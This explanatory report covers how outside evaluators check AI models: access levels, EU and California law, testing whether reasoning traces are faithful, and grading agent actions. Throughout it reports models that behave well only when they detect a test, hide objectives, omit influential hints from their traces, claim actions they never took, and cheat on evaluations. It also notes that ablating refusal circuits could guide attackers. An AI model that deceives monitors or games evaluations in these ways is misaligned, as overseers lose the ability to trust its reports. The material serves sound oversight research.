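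A reasoning trace might reveal the model's assumption that the doctor is a man, if the model happens to write it down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers who use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, mostly reward the final answer and don't supervise the trace directly. The trace may therefore include something that the rewards discourage in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. A trace that doesn't mention gender gives the evaluator much less information, because a model can choose between "el" and "la" without writing anything first.

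With white-box access, the evaluator can read the unit's activation for that sentence, then turn the unit off and see whether "El" changes to "La". With access to the model from before a round of training, the evaluator would also be able to see whether the unit took on this role during that round.

Documents can't provide any of this access. A summary of the training data might show how many of the doctors in it were women, but not what the model learned from those examples.

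Terms for these levels vary. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, adopt a scale that starts with querying the model and then reading documents about it. They call contractual access to activations "grey-box" and reserve "white-box" for full access to the weights, training data and training process. Their last level is verification by a state with legal authority over the developer, as in China.

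### The argument that behavioural evidence is too weak

Seth and Sankarapu, of the company Lexsi Labs, argue that governments now want assurances that behavioural tests cannot provide. In their view, such tests are enough to show that a model has some capability, or that its bias or sensitivity to disturbances stays within stated limits, but not that it has no hidden objective or isn't deceiving anyone. The test record would look the same either way, as it does with models that follow the rules only when they recognise a test.

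In the shortcut example, if models with the shortcut learned to behave like sound ones during testing, the test would flag 10% of both groups. A clean result would then leave the probability of a shortcut unchanged at 20%.

Seth and Sankarapu summarise the usual work of four organisations to see what outside evaluators can currently supply. AISI tested more than 30 leading models in 2024 and 2025, mostly through their behaviour, with deeper voluntary access to some. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, studies their behaviour under confidentiality agreements. Apollo Research also receives documents, and FAR.AI, which tries to break through models' safeguards, gets some additional access for particular purposes. According to the summary, none of them routinely publishes evidence about internal mechanisms that others could reproduce and connect to a specific legal claim.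 Seth and Sankarapu attribute this to the access the evaluators get and don't blame the evaluators themselves.

They then compare that access with what 21 laws, codes and other documents seem to assume, and call the difference the audit gap. In their judgement, every document has this gap for at least one of the claims it covers. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, comes closest to avoiding it because it mostly covers things that behavioural tests can measure.

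The comparison has weaknesses. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also mix two problems. They list tests and documents as the evidence California's law accepts, but give the law their worst rating because such evidence couldn't prove the absence of a catastrophic risk. More access to the same kind of evidence would not fix that. They concede that many governments may deliberately ask for a careful process rather than proof of a result.

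As a first remedy, they propose that laws state what behavioural tests can establish and set a different standard for claims that something is absent. They also want developers to extend voluntary pre-release testing to include evidence about systems' internals, and they outline a pilot.

In the pilot, the developer claims that the model reliably behaves a certain way in a certain context, for example that it refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon. The developer supports the claim with a comparison of the model before and after safety training, an experiment that switches off the parts thought to cause the refusals, and a probe. An independent verifier repeats all three and publishes the outcome even if the evidence fails to reproduce. The work has a fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single H100 AI chip.

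An independent body sets minimum thresholds before the evaluation starts. The probe must have an AUROC of at least 0.95, meaning it correctly ranks a random pair of cases, one of each kind, at least 95% of the time. Switching off the chosen parts must lower refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The developer and the verifier can agree on stricter thresholds but not looser ones.

Seth and Sankarapu base the probe's threshold on a 2025 study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how rare deception is. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, only about 9% of the responses flagged at the 95% detection rate will be deceptive.

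The pilot would be worth running, but it wouldn't test the claims that worry Seth and Sankarapu most. Refusing certain requests is a behavior, and evidence of it would not show that a model has no hidden objective. The pilot would mainly show whether outsiders can reproduce internal evidence at all. Even that is currently realistic only for models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, and Seth and Sankarapu call the full procedure aspirational for models with 405 billion or more.

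They do follow the advice to name a refuting result. They would substantially revise their position if, over two or three years, existing evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence, or if the pilots showed that internal evidence was no better than good behavioural tests at telling sound models from deceptive ones.

### What the law requires

The EU lets its regulators look inside a model but does not require anyone to do so routinely. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to judge whether its developer complies, if other information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that does not provide it.

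*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, after Seth and Sankarapu's paper, sets out the access that the European Commission may request from a developer. The Commission may request the weights, access to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also tell the developer to disable logs that would track what the evaluators do. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and it goes only to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so an evaluator such as METR would need to be appointed to get it.

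The AI Act also requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interpret the systems' output correctly. Seth and Sankarapu note that the Act sets no standard for how closely an interpretation must match what the system did, so even a rough account of which inputs mattered might comply.

Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signing it is optional, as ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, and its safety chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires rigorous evaluations and suggests ways to show that an evaluation qualifies, such as inspecting trajectories in detail and using reasoning traces that evaluators can read and that represent the model's "inner workings". Developers could instead demonstrate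 rigour in other ways.

The code is more specific about outside evaluators. As the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes it, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is comparably safe to an earlier one or a reasonable search finds no evaluator. They must give these evaluators adequate access, which may include activations, reasoning traces and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The code's glossary defines the word as suitable and necessary for the purpose, so developers and evaluators could still easily disagree about how much access is required.

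California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires much less. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. They must publish a safety framework and, for each new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could truthfully report that none did. These duties don't require anyone to examine activations or reasoning traces. A California State Assembly committee called the bill a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

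SB 53 has civil penalties, enforced by the state's Attorney General. Seth and Sankarapu wrongly say that it dropped the civil penalties in an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. That gives developers a legal reason to word their claims carefully, for example by writing "we found no sign of deception in these tests", which is much easier to defend than "the model does not deceive".

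The law requires developers to report certain serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. But LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws don't specify what evidence developers must keep. The traces or activations that could help explain why a model did something may be gone by the time anyone investigates.

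### Why developers limit access

Developers have reasons to give outsiders less access than they ask for. The most serious is theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and each additional person with access is another way for the weights to leak. Charnock and colleagues also discuss the burden that providing access places on developers' limited capacity. Weights, training data and early versions of a model are valuable to competitors too, and SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. Evaluation results can also be dangerous, since an attacker could use an experiment that finds the parts of a model responsible for refusing harmful requests to learn which parts to disable.

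These reasons count most strongly against handing over the weights, which many tests don't require. An evaluator can send a probe to the developer, who runs it and returns the scores. The evaluator then has to trust that the developer ran it properly and on the right model. The pilot addresses this with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the verifier can run agreed tests but can't copy the weights. For the translation model, an evaluator might need only the ordinary interface and 200 sentences about people's jobs.

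## Checking written reasoning

An evaluator can start checking a model's reasoning trace without access to the model's weights. Checking the steps can reveal mistakes, but even a flawless trace may have had little to do with the answer, so the evaluator also needs experiments to test whether the model relied on what it wrote. Some developers show outsiders only a summary of the trace, which can leave out a faulty step.

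### Checking the steps

Suppose a school buys 12 boxes of 15 pens, gives away 30 pens and divides the rest equally among 5 classes. Each class gets 30 pens, because 12 × 15 = 180, 180 − 30 = 150 and 150 ÷ 5 = 30. A model writes:

1. 12 × 15 = 170
2. 170 − 30 = 150
3. 150 ÷ 5 = 30

The first model's result for the first step is 10 too low, but it mistakenly adds the 10 back in the second step, so its final answer is right. A second model makes the same mistake in the first step but then calculates correctly, getting 140 and then 28. Its final answer is wrong, even though it makes fewer mistakes than the first model.

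Nwadike and colleagues propose reporting the correctness of answers and of traces separately, with two measures for the traces:

step validity rate (SVR) = average, over all traces, of correct steps ÷ total steps

verified solution rate (VSR) = share of traces in which every step is correct

| Trace | Answer | Correct steps | Every step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | right | 3 of 3 | yes |
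| Two errors that cancel | right | 1 of 3 | no |
| One error carried through | wrong | 2 of 3 | no |
| All three together | accuracy 67% | SVR 67% | VSR 33% |

Both measures depend on how the evaluator splits up the text. If the first model had added seven trivially true steps, such as "there are 5 classes", its step validity rate would have risen from 33% to 80% with both errors still in place. Adding trivial steps can't raise the verified solution rate, but this rate penalizes long traces. If a model gets 98% of its steps right and its errors are independent, only 36% of its 50-step traces will be flawless. Models also often backtrack after a mistake, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand whether an abandoned attempt counts against the trace.

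Redoing the calculation is the most reliable way to check a step, but it only tests the arithmetic. If the question had said 6 classes, "150 ÷ 5 = 30" would still pass, even though 5 would be the wrong divisor. A proof checker can check more than arithmetic when the model writes in a formal language. For most other text, the evaluator needs a rubric, which is a list of written criteria such as "uses every quantity as the question describes it", and a person or a second model to apply it. Nwadike and colleagues accept rubrics as a fallback but want evaluators to treat the resulting judgments as weaker evidence.

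### Who labels the steps

People made the early judgements about steps. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared training on final answers with training on the steps, using school-level word problems. Both approaches gave similar rates of wrong answers, but correct steps required either judgements about steps or a learned grader that imitated them. In their best system, 3.4% of the solutions with right answers contained a reasoning error, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work.

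In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI did this on a much larger scale, collecting about 800,000 judgements on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition problems for a dataset called PRM800K. Labellers stopped at the first incorrect step in each solution, so they didn't have to decide whether "170 − 30 = 140" is correct when the 170 is wrong. The researchers trained one grader on these labels and another on final answers alone, then had each pick the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem. The grader trained on steps picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the grader trained on final answers.

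A grader can pick out a good solution without being able to find the error in a bad one. ProcessBench, which Chujie Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, tests error-finding directly. For each of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, the grader must identify the first wrong step or say there is none. The score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors, so that a grader that never reports an error gets zero. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 87.9 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. Graders trained on step labels did poorly on problems harder than those in their training data.

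Those models date from 2024, and today's are much stronger, but their solutions are also harder to check. Hard2Verify, another 2025 benchmark, therefore uses leading models' answers to recent, open-ended mathematics questions. Labelling the answers took people more than 500 hours. Hard2Verify tested 29 graders, and most of the open-weight ones did worse than the commercial ones.

Even a good grader can wrongly flag many long traces. If it flags 2% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in 64% of flawless 50-step traces. An evaluator should therefore measure the grader's error rates on traces of the same length and difficulty as those in the test.

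Some graders, such as *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026), score the form of an argument without judging whether it is correct. A small model labels each sentence as, for instance, a claim, a piece of evidence or an expression of doubt. A set of rules then rewards sound units and sequences, such as evidence followed by a claim. The labelling is only moderately reliable, with an average F1 score of 0.67 (1 is perfect) against human labels. Across 39 benchmarks and seven models, the argument scores had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy.

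Despite that correlation, the score doesn't check validity, because the pen trace with two cancelling errors has the same form as the correct one. The correlation may also come partly from differences between the benchmarks, if models write tidier arguments on easier questions. On the AIME mathematics competition, DeepSeek R1 answered 92% of the questions correctly with a form score of 0.581, while the smaller of two OpenAI open-weight models answered 65% correctly with a form score of 0.623.

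### Changing the trace to see whether the answer changes

None of these checks can detect a model that worked out the answer in some other way and then wrote a correct derivation. An evaluator can test whether the model relied on its trace by editing the trace and letting the model continue. For example, the evaluator could replace 180 with 200 in the correct solution to the pen problem. A model that relies on the trace should then subtract 30, get 170, and answer 34.

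If it still answers 30, it may have ignored the trace. But it may also have noticed that 12 × 15 isn't 200 and corrected the figure, which is what a careful reader of its own work should do. The evaluator can often tell by letting the model write out the remaining steps and looking for the correction. An answer of 34 is also better evidence than some other wrong answer, which might only show that the altered text confused the model. Nwadike and colleagues build this into a measure:

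intervention faithfulness rate (IFR) = average, over all traces, of alterations that changed the answer as expected ÷ alterations made

Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this type in 2023 on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut traces off at various points and made the model answer from what was left. In a separate test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. On algebra word problems, cutting the trace changed the answer in about 44% of cases, averaged over the cut points, and inserting a mistake changed it in about 52%. On an easy science test, the figures were about 2% and 7%. The same model thus depended on its trace far more for the algebra problems than for the science test.

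Lanham and colleagues also tested two less obvious ways a trace might help. The extra text might give the model more time to compute, whatever the words were, so they replaced the trace with a row of dots, but accuracy didn't improve over answering directly. The model might also have hidden information in the trace's exact wording, but the benefit remained when they paraphrased it.

On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on their traces. This makes sense if a model needs to write only when it can't solve the problem otherwise. It also means that a rate measured on one model is a poor guide to its successor's.

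Outside evaluators can't always run these tests, because cutting or corrupting a trace requires making the model continue from edited text, and some commercial interfaces don't allow that.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

The hint test needs less access, because the evaluator changes only the question. The evaluator asks it once unchanged and once with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably influenced it, and the evaluator checks the trace for any mention of the cue.

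In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude would mention cues in the prompt that swayed their answers. In one version, the researchers rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right option was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported the answer the cue favoured, only one mentioned the cue.

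Those models had not been trained to reason at length before answering. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had been, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, using six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a user's opinion, and others were suspicious, such as a note that the answer came from unauthorised access to a system. When the hint changed the answer, Claude's written reasoning mentioned using it 25% of the time on average, and R1's 39%. For the note about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

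The rate at which a model discloses its use of a hint needs a correction for chance, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 when given the hint, and on 20 when the questions are repeated without it. The hint then explains about 180 of the switches. If 45 reasoning traces mention using the hint, the disclosure rate is 45 out of 180, or 25%. Dividing by all 200 switches would give 22.5%, which slightly understates the rate.

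Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in 2025 that the hint test confuses an incomplete trace with an unfaithful one. A network's computation is spread over many parts, so a short text can't mention everything that influenced the answer. Suppose a hint favouring option C leads the model to write an argument for C, and that argument then leads it to answer C. The trace doesn't mention the hint, but the model did rely on what it wrote. When Zaman and Srivastava tested open-weight models, many of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, including more than half of them for some models. They also found that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer through the trace.

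The evidence from a measure called faithful@k is weaker than it looks. A model passes if at least one of k sampled traces mentions the hint, and disclosure rose to as much as 90% in some settings as k increased. But if each trace has a 25% chance of mentioning the hint, independently of the others, eight traces will include at least one mention about 90% of the time. A high score therefore shows that the model can mention the hint, but someone who reads a single trace would still find no mention of it three times out of four.

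Zaman and Srivastava are right that a low disclosure rate doesn't prove that a model didn't use its trace. How much this matters depends on what the evaluator needs to know. If a model turns down a loan because of the applicant's name but its trace gives income as the reason, the bank needs to know about the name, even if the model did use the income argument to reach its decision. An evaluator can use the hint test to estimate how often traces omit such an influence, and the cutting and corrupting tests to check whether the model used what it wrote.

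### What training on final answers does to traces

Developers mostly reward models only for the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to test whether this also teaches models to rely on their reasoning traces and write them clearly.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is a refined version of the cutting test. Take a trace of T tokens that leads to some answer. For each k from 1 to T, keep only the first k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p(k) that it gives to the answer it reached with the full trace. CIR is the average difference between p(k) and the probability p(T) after the full trace:

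CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p(k), p(T)), summed over k = 1, …, T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution covers only two outcomes, this answer or any other. With m as the midpoint of p and q:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

KL(p, m) = p log(p/m) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − m))

The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. Suppose a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 25% until it has written nine-tenths of the trace, and 90% from then on. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence between 25% and 90% is about 0.34, so CIR is about 0.9 × 0.34 = 0.31. If the probability jumps after the first tenth instead, CIR is about 0.03.

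A low CIR can therefore mean that the model's answer was fixed before it wrote anything, or that it solved the problem in the first few lines and spent the rest of the trace checking. The average alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but a plot of p(k) would.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the trace is clear enough for someone else to follow. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to work it out twice, once with the question and the trace and once with the trace alone:

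SR = 1 if the two answers agree, and 0 otherwise

A task's score is the average over its traces. SR is lenient, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because a trace can skip steps and still score 1. SR also doesn't measure validity. The pen trace with the cancelling errors would probably score 1, because anyone who reads "150 ÷ 5" will fill in 30 whether or not they have seen the question.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, rewarding only the final answer. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, so cutting the trace made almost no difference on those tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

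They suspected that the model could solve many of these tasks without reasoning in writing, so they trained another copy to answer directly. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the copy that wrote no reasoning scored about 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, the copy that wrote reasoning scored 18 points higher. This supports the view that the low scores meant the traces weren't needed. If the model had been solving the problem early in its trace and then checking its work, it should have done worse without the trace.

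Yu and colleagues then found two ways to raise the scores. One was to have the model imitate a small number of reasoning traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, with the answers left out, before the usual training. They did this for eight tasks on which both scores were close to zero.

| Expert traces imitated first | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
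| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no expert traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. One task involves a series of operations on a grid of numbers. The model had mostly restated the instructions, but after imitating 64 traces it wrote out the grid after each operation.

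The other remedy needs no expert traces. It adds one of the two measures to the reward:

reward = score for the final answer + α × SR

or the same with β × CIR in place of α × SR. With α or β set to 1, rewarding either measure generally raised both, at about the same accuracy as before. Because a model could raise SR just by copying the question into its trace, Yu and colleagues also computed a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. Whether such scores stay informative under heavier training is a separate problem.

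These models are small and had not previously been trained to reason at length. Leading models get far more of this training, on much harder problems, so the 19 out of 40 figure shouldn't be applied to them. But for leading models too, a rise in accuracy isn't evidence that a model has come to rely on its traces.

### The case for traces

Nwadike and colleagues know about most of these difficulties but still consider written traces the best basis for evaluating reasoning. Much of their case depends on defining reasoning as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on the results of earlier steps. Such a search can need more steps than a single run allows, so the model has to write. They cite a proof that an idealised language model can carry out any computation of a given number of steps if it is allowed that many writing steps.

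The proof is about what such a model could do, but a real model with the same freedom may still write a trace it doesn't use, as Qwen often did. Nwadike and colleagues respond that researchers should measure and improve faithfulness rather than give up on traces. They cite training methods that have strengthened the link between traces and answers, and Yu and colleagues' results are further evidence that this is possible.

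They also set out levels of evidence for claims about reasoning. At Level 0, a developer reports only how often the answers are right. At Level 1, the developer also publishes the model's reasoning traces, without testing them. At Level 2, someone has checked the steps and reports a measure such as SVR or VSR. Most announcements that a model is good at "reasoning" rest on Level 0 evidence, so even Level 2 would be a considerable improvement.

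But a trace can reach Level 2, the top level, without any evidence of faithfulness, just as the student who copied correct working would pass. Nwadike and colleagues recommend adding the intervention faithfulness rate "whenever feasible", but requiring it would make more sense when the claim is about how a model got its answer.

They also add a measure of accuracy when the model may write only a limited number of tokens. If it gets 20% right with 100 tokens, 50% with 1,000 and 80% with 10,000, the average is 50%. A higher average means that the model needs less writing. However, a model that has memorised every answer averages 100% without doing any reasoning in their sense. The accuracy at each limit is more useful, since a model that searches should need more tokens on harder problems.

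### Changing the evidence

A model can rely on its reasoning trace, make no errors in it and still reason badly, for example by sticking to its first idea when the evidence contradicts it. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes testing for this by changing the evidence while the model is working and checking whether the matching part of its reasoning changes. The paper doesn't report how models perform.

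Suppose a model is investigating why a shop's online orders fell on Tuesday. It writes that the fall began at noon, that it affected only phones, and that the payment service was probably down. The evaluator saves the work at this point and continues it in three copies. One receives a log showing that payments worked all day, another a log about the shop's newsletter, and the third nothing new. The model should drop the payment theory and keep the two observations in the first copy, but it has no new reason to change anything in the other two.

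The test is informative because it compares the copies. Suppose the evaluator runs each copy 20 times, and the model drops the payment theory in 17 runs with the payment log, 2 with the newsletter log and 3 with nothing new. The model is then responding to the evidence. If the counts were 17, 15 and 16, it would be dropping the theory regardless of the evidence, but someone who saw only the first copy's results could still conclude that it was responding to the payment log.

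Kim and Kim also want evaluators to report how many attempts, tokens and tool calls a model had. A model that solves a puzzle after ten tries may have learned something from each failure, or it may have made ten independent guesses. If each guess has a 30% chance of being right, ten such guesses will include a right one 97% of the time.

In a puzzle about transforming coloured grids, an evaluator can use two tests to check whether a model has found the rule. The first changes the colours but keeps the rule, and the second changes the rule but keeps the colours. A model that has found the rule should cope with the new colours and also detect the new rule. Evaluators need both tests because a model that ignores the changed feature will look robust on the first, while a model that reacts to every change will look sensitive to the rule on the second.

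It can be hard to change just one thing. New colours may make a puzzle harder to read, and adding a log may lead the model to treat it as important. The method also tests observable behaviour, and Kim and Kim don't claim that it identifies the mechanism inside the model. A model could revise its written theory while some other computation produces the answer, so an evaluator would also need to alter the trace.

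### Problems that models solve without writing

Traces are most useful when a model has to write in order to solve the problem. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning. An earlier study found that, with written reasoning allowed, the length of software tasks models could complete doubled about every 182 days. Redwood Research found that, without written reasoning, the length of tasks models could complete grew about half as fast.

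Models can nevertheless do much more without writing out their reasoning than they could until recently. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on AISI's tests of leading models, which included mathematics problems that the models had to solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier had solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times indicate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model took.

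That is a nearly sevenfold increase. At the pace Redwood Research found, roughly one doubling a year, it would have taken almost three years. The two sets of problems differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the slower growth without writing can't be relied on to continue.

GPT-6 Astra can solve much harder problems without writing than its predecessors could, though the limited depth of a single run still puts some out of reach. A problem's difficulty is therefore weaker evidence that the model worked out its answer in writing, although the finding doesn't show that the model ignores its trace when it is free to write one.

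Deciding to copy a file without permission, or to give a deliberately poor answer, probably takes much less thought than a 40-minute competition problem. A model that can solve such a problem without writing out its reasoning could also plan simple misconduct without writing it down. To rule this out, evaluators who read traces to catch misconduct also need to look at what the model did.

An evaluator can measure how much a model depends on written reasoning in a given test by running the same tasks with written reasoning forbidden. If the model gets 85% right with it and 83% without it, the model hardly needed the written reasoning, which is weak evidence of how it got its answers unless altering the reasoning changes them. If accuracy falls from 85% to 20%, the model probably relied heavily on the written steps, and the evaluator has good reason to spend time checking them.

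## Checking the actions of an agent

An agent's tool calls leave a record that doesn't depend on what the model writes about them. Suppose a shop's agent is processing a customer's refund. If it opens another customer's file, the log contains that call whether or not the reasoning trace mentions it.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the refund agent, the trajectory should therefore include copies of the shop's databases from before and after the run.

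Much of the checking involves comparing one part of this record with another. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) compare what an agent tells the customer with the data it retrieved, and what it says about company policy with the policy itself. They also check its actions against the policy, and its claims about those actions against the tool calls. An agent that writes "I've refunded your £80" when the log contains no refund has made a false claim, even if it explained the returns policy well.

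### Writing the rules before the run

The evaluator should list the required and forbidden means before seeing any trajectories. Someone who decides afterwards what counts as a violation can easily excuse a favoured model without meaning to. For the refund agent, a short list might be enough:

| Rule | Evidence | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the customer's identity before paying | order of the tool calls | program |
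| Pay no more than £100 without staff approval | refund call and approval record | program |
| Open no other customer's file | inputs to the tool calls | program |
| Change no other customer's records | databases before and after | program |
| Describe the returns policy correctly | replies and policy text | model, with human checks |

*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), advises evaluators to tell the agent all the rules they intend to enforce and no others. Some of CAISI's own earlier instructions left out rules it cared about. Another confined agents to the information provided, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the source code of the software they were testing, as human researchers often do. Clearer instructions also reduced false alarms from CAISI's automated reviewer.

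When grading doesn't match the instructions, it can reward agents for disobeying them. Anthropic reports that METR found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grading required agents to exceed it. This penalized models that followed the instructions.

Anthropic recommends using programs as graders where possible, models where necessary, and people to check the models. A program costs little to run and gives the same result every time, but it can reject a valid action or answer in a form its author didn't expect. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader marked 96.12 as wrong when the expected answer was 96.124991…. After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the model scored 95%.

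Anthropic suggests having a model grader judge each question separately and letting it answer "Unknown". CAISI began with graders that flagged too much, had people review the flags, and found unclear rules by looking at cases where graders disagreed. Its graders became more reliable when they were given the intended solution.

### Grading whole trajectories with a checklist

In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote yes-or-no questions for each research task about the tools the agent should use, the sources it should open and the facts it should find on the way. A model then read the entire trajectory and answered the questions, under instructions to check every claimed tool call against the log. The compliance score is the share of questions answered yes. A weighted version deducts more for skipping steps that the researchers considered risky to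 skip.

The researchers used 15 tasks from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants, with 99 checklist questions. Because some GAIA answers had leaked onto the web, they also wrote five new tasks with 34 questions. One new task asked how many points Formula 1 drivers older than 28 scored in the race after the one where Kimi Räikkönen said "leave me alone, I know what I'm doing".

GPT-4.1 got the right answer and met 11 of the 12 requirements, but it added up the points itself instead of running code. The requirement to run code was heavily weighted, so it scored 84 rather than the 92 it would have scored with equal weights. GPT-4.1 mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong because it made a mistake about which drivers to count. o3-mini scored 25. It never looked up the race calendar, settled on the wrong race and wrote as if it had run code to get the total.

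| Agent | Weighted compliance, GAIA | Right answers, GAIA | Weighted compliance, new tasks | Right answers, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 8 of 15 | 79.8 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.2 | 5 of 15 | 79.6 | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini | 44.3 | 6 of 15 | 39.7 | 2 of 5 |

On the GAIA tasks, o3-mini and GPT-4.1 mini got almost the same number right, but their compliance scores are 26 points apart. The sample is too small to rank the models by accuracy, and all three are old, so the study is more useful as a test of the grader. GPT-4.1 agreed with human annotators on about 96% of the GAIA checklist answers and 98% of the others. It also matched people on 94% and 98% of the answers about o3-mini, which met only about half of its requirements, so a grader that always answered yes would have done much worse there. As a grader, o3-mini matched people on only 74% of the new tasks' questions.

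### Successes that broke the rules

Once the grader has marked the violations, the evaluator has to decide what to do with runs that reached the goal by forbidden means. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 runs succeed and 60 of those used forbidden means:

legitimate success rate = (600 − 60) / 1,000 = 54%

The 60 runs stay in the denominator because they were attempts that didn't reach the goal within the rules. Discarding them would give 540 / 940, or 57%, which assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. That is doubtful if the agent breaks rules mainly when it is stuck. The 54% may still understate the agent's ability, since it might have solved some of the 60 tasks within the rules if the forbidden means had been unavailable.

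How an evaluation scores runs in which the agent cheated can greatly change the result. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measuring length by how long the tasks take people. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted as success, and 71 hours when runs with cheating were discarded, with a 95% interval for the last figure of 13 to 11,400 hours. Discarding those runs left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement.

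Cao and colleagues applied a stricter version of the correction to τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers. They counted a success only if the run also passed six checks on conduct and communication. In the shop tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%, which put Mistral behind Kimi. Across both settings, between 27% and 78% of a model's successes failed at least one check.

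The researchers read all 131 successes that the graders had flagged in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. But the six checks cover much more than whether an agent used forbidden means. An agent that only misstates a policy fails in the same way as one that makes an unauthorized payment, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk.

### How often models try to cheat

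AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, measured rule-breaking in tests of hacking ability. In each task, the model has to find a flag, a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. It is allowed to hack only certain targets and must follow stated rules. AISI defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut, workaround or solution that the task wasn't meant to permit. This counts as cheating whether or not the model intended to deceive.

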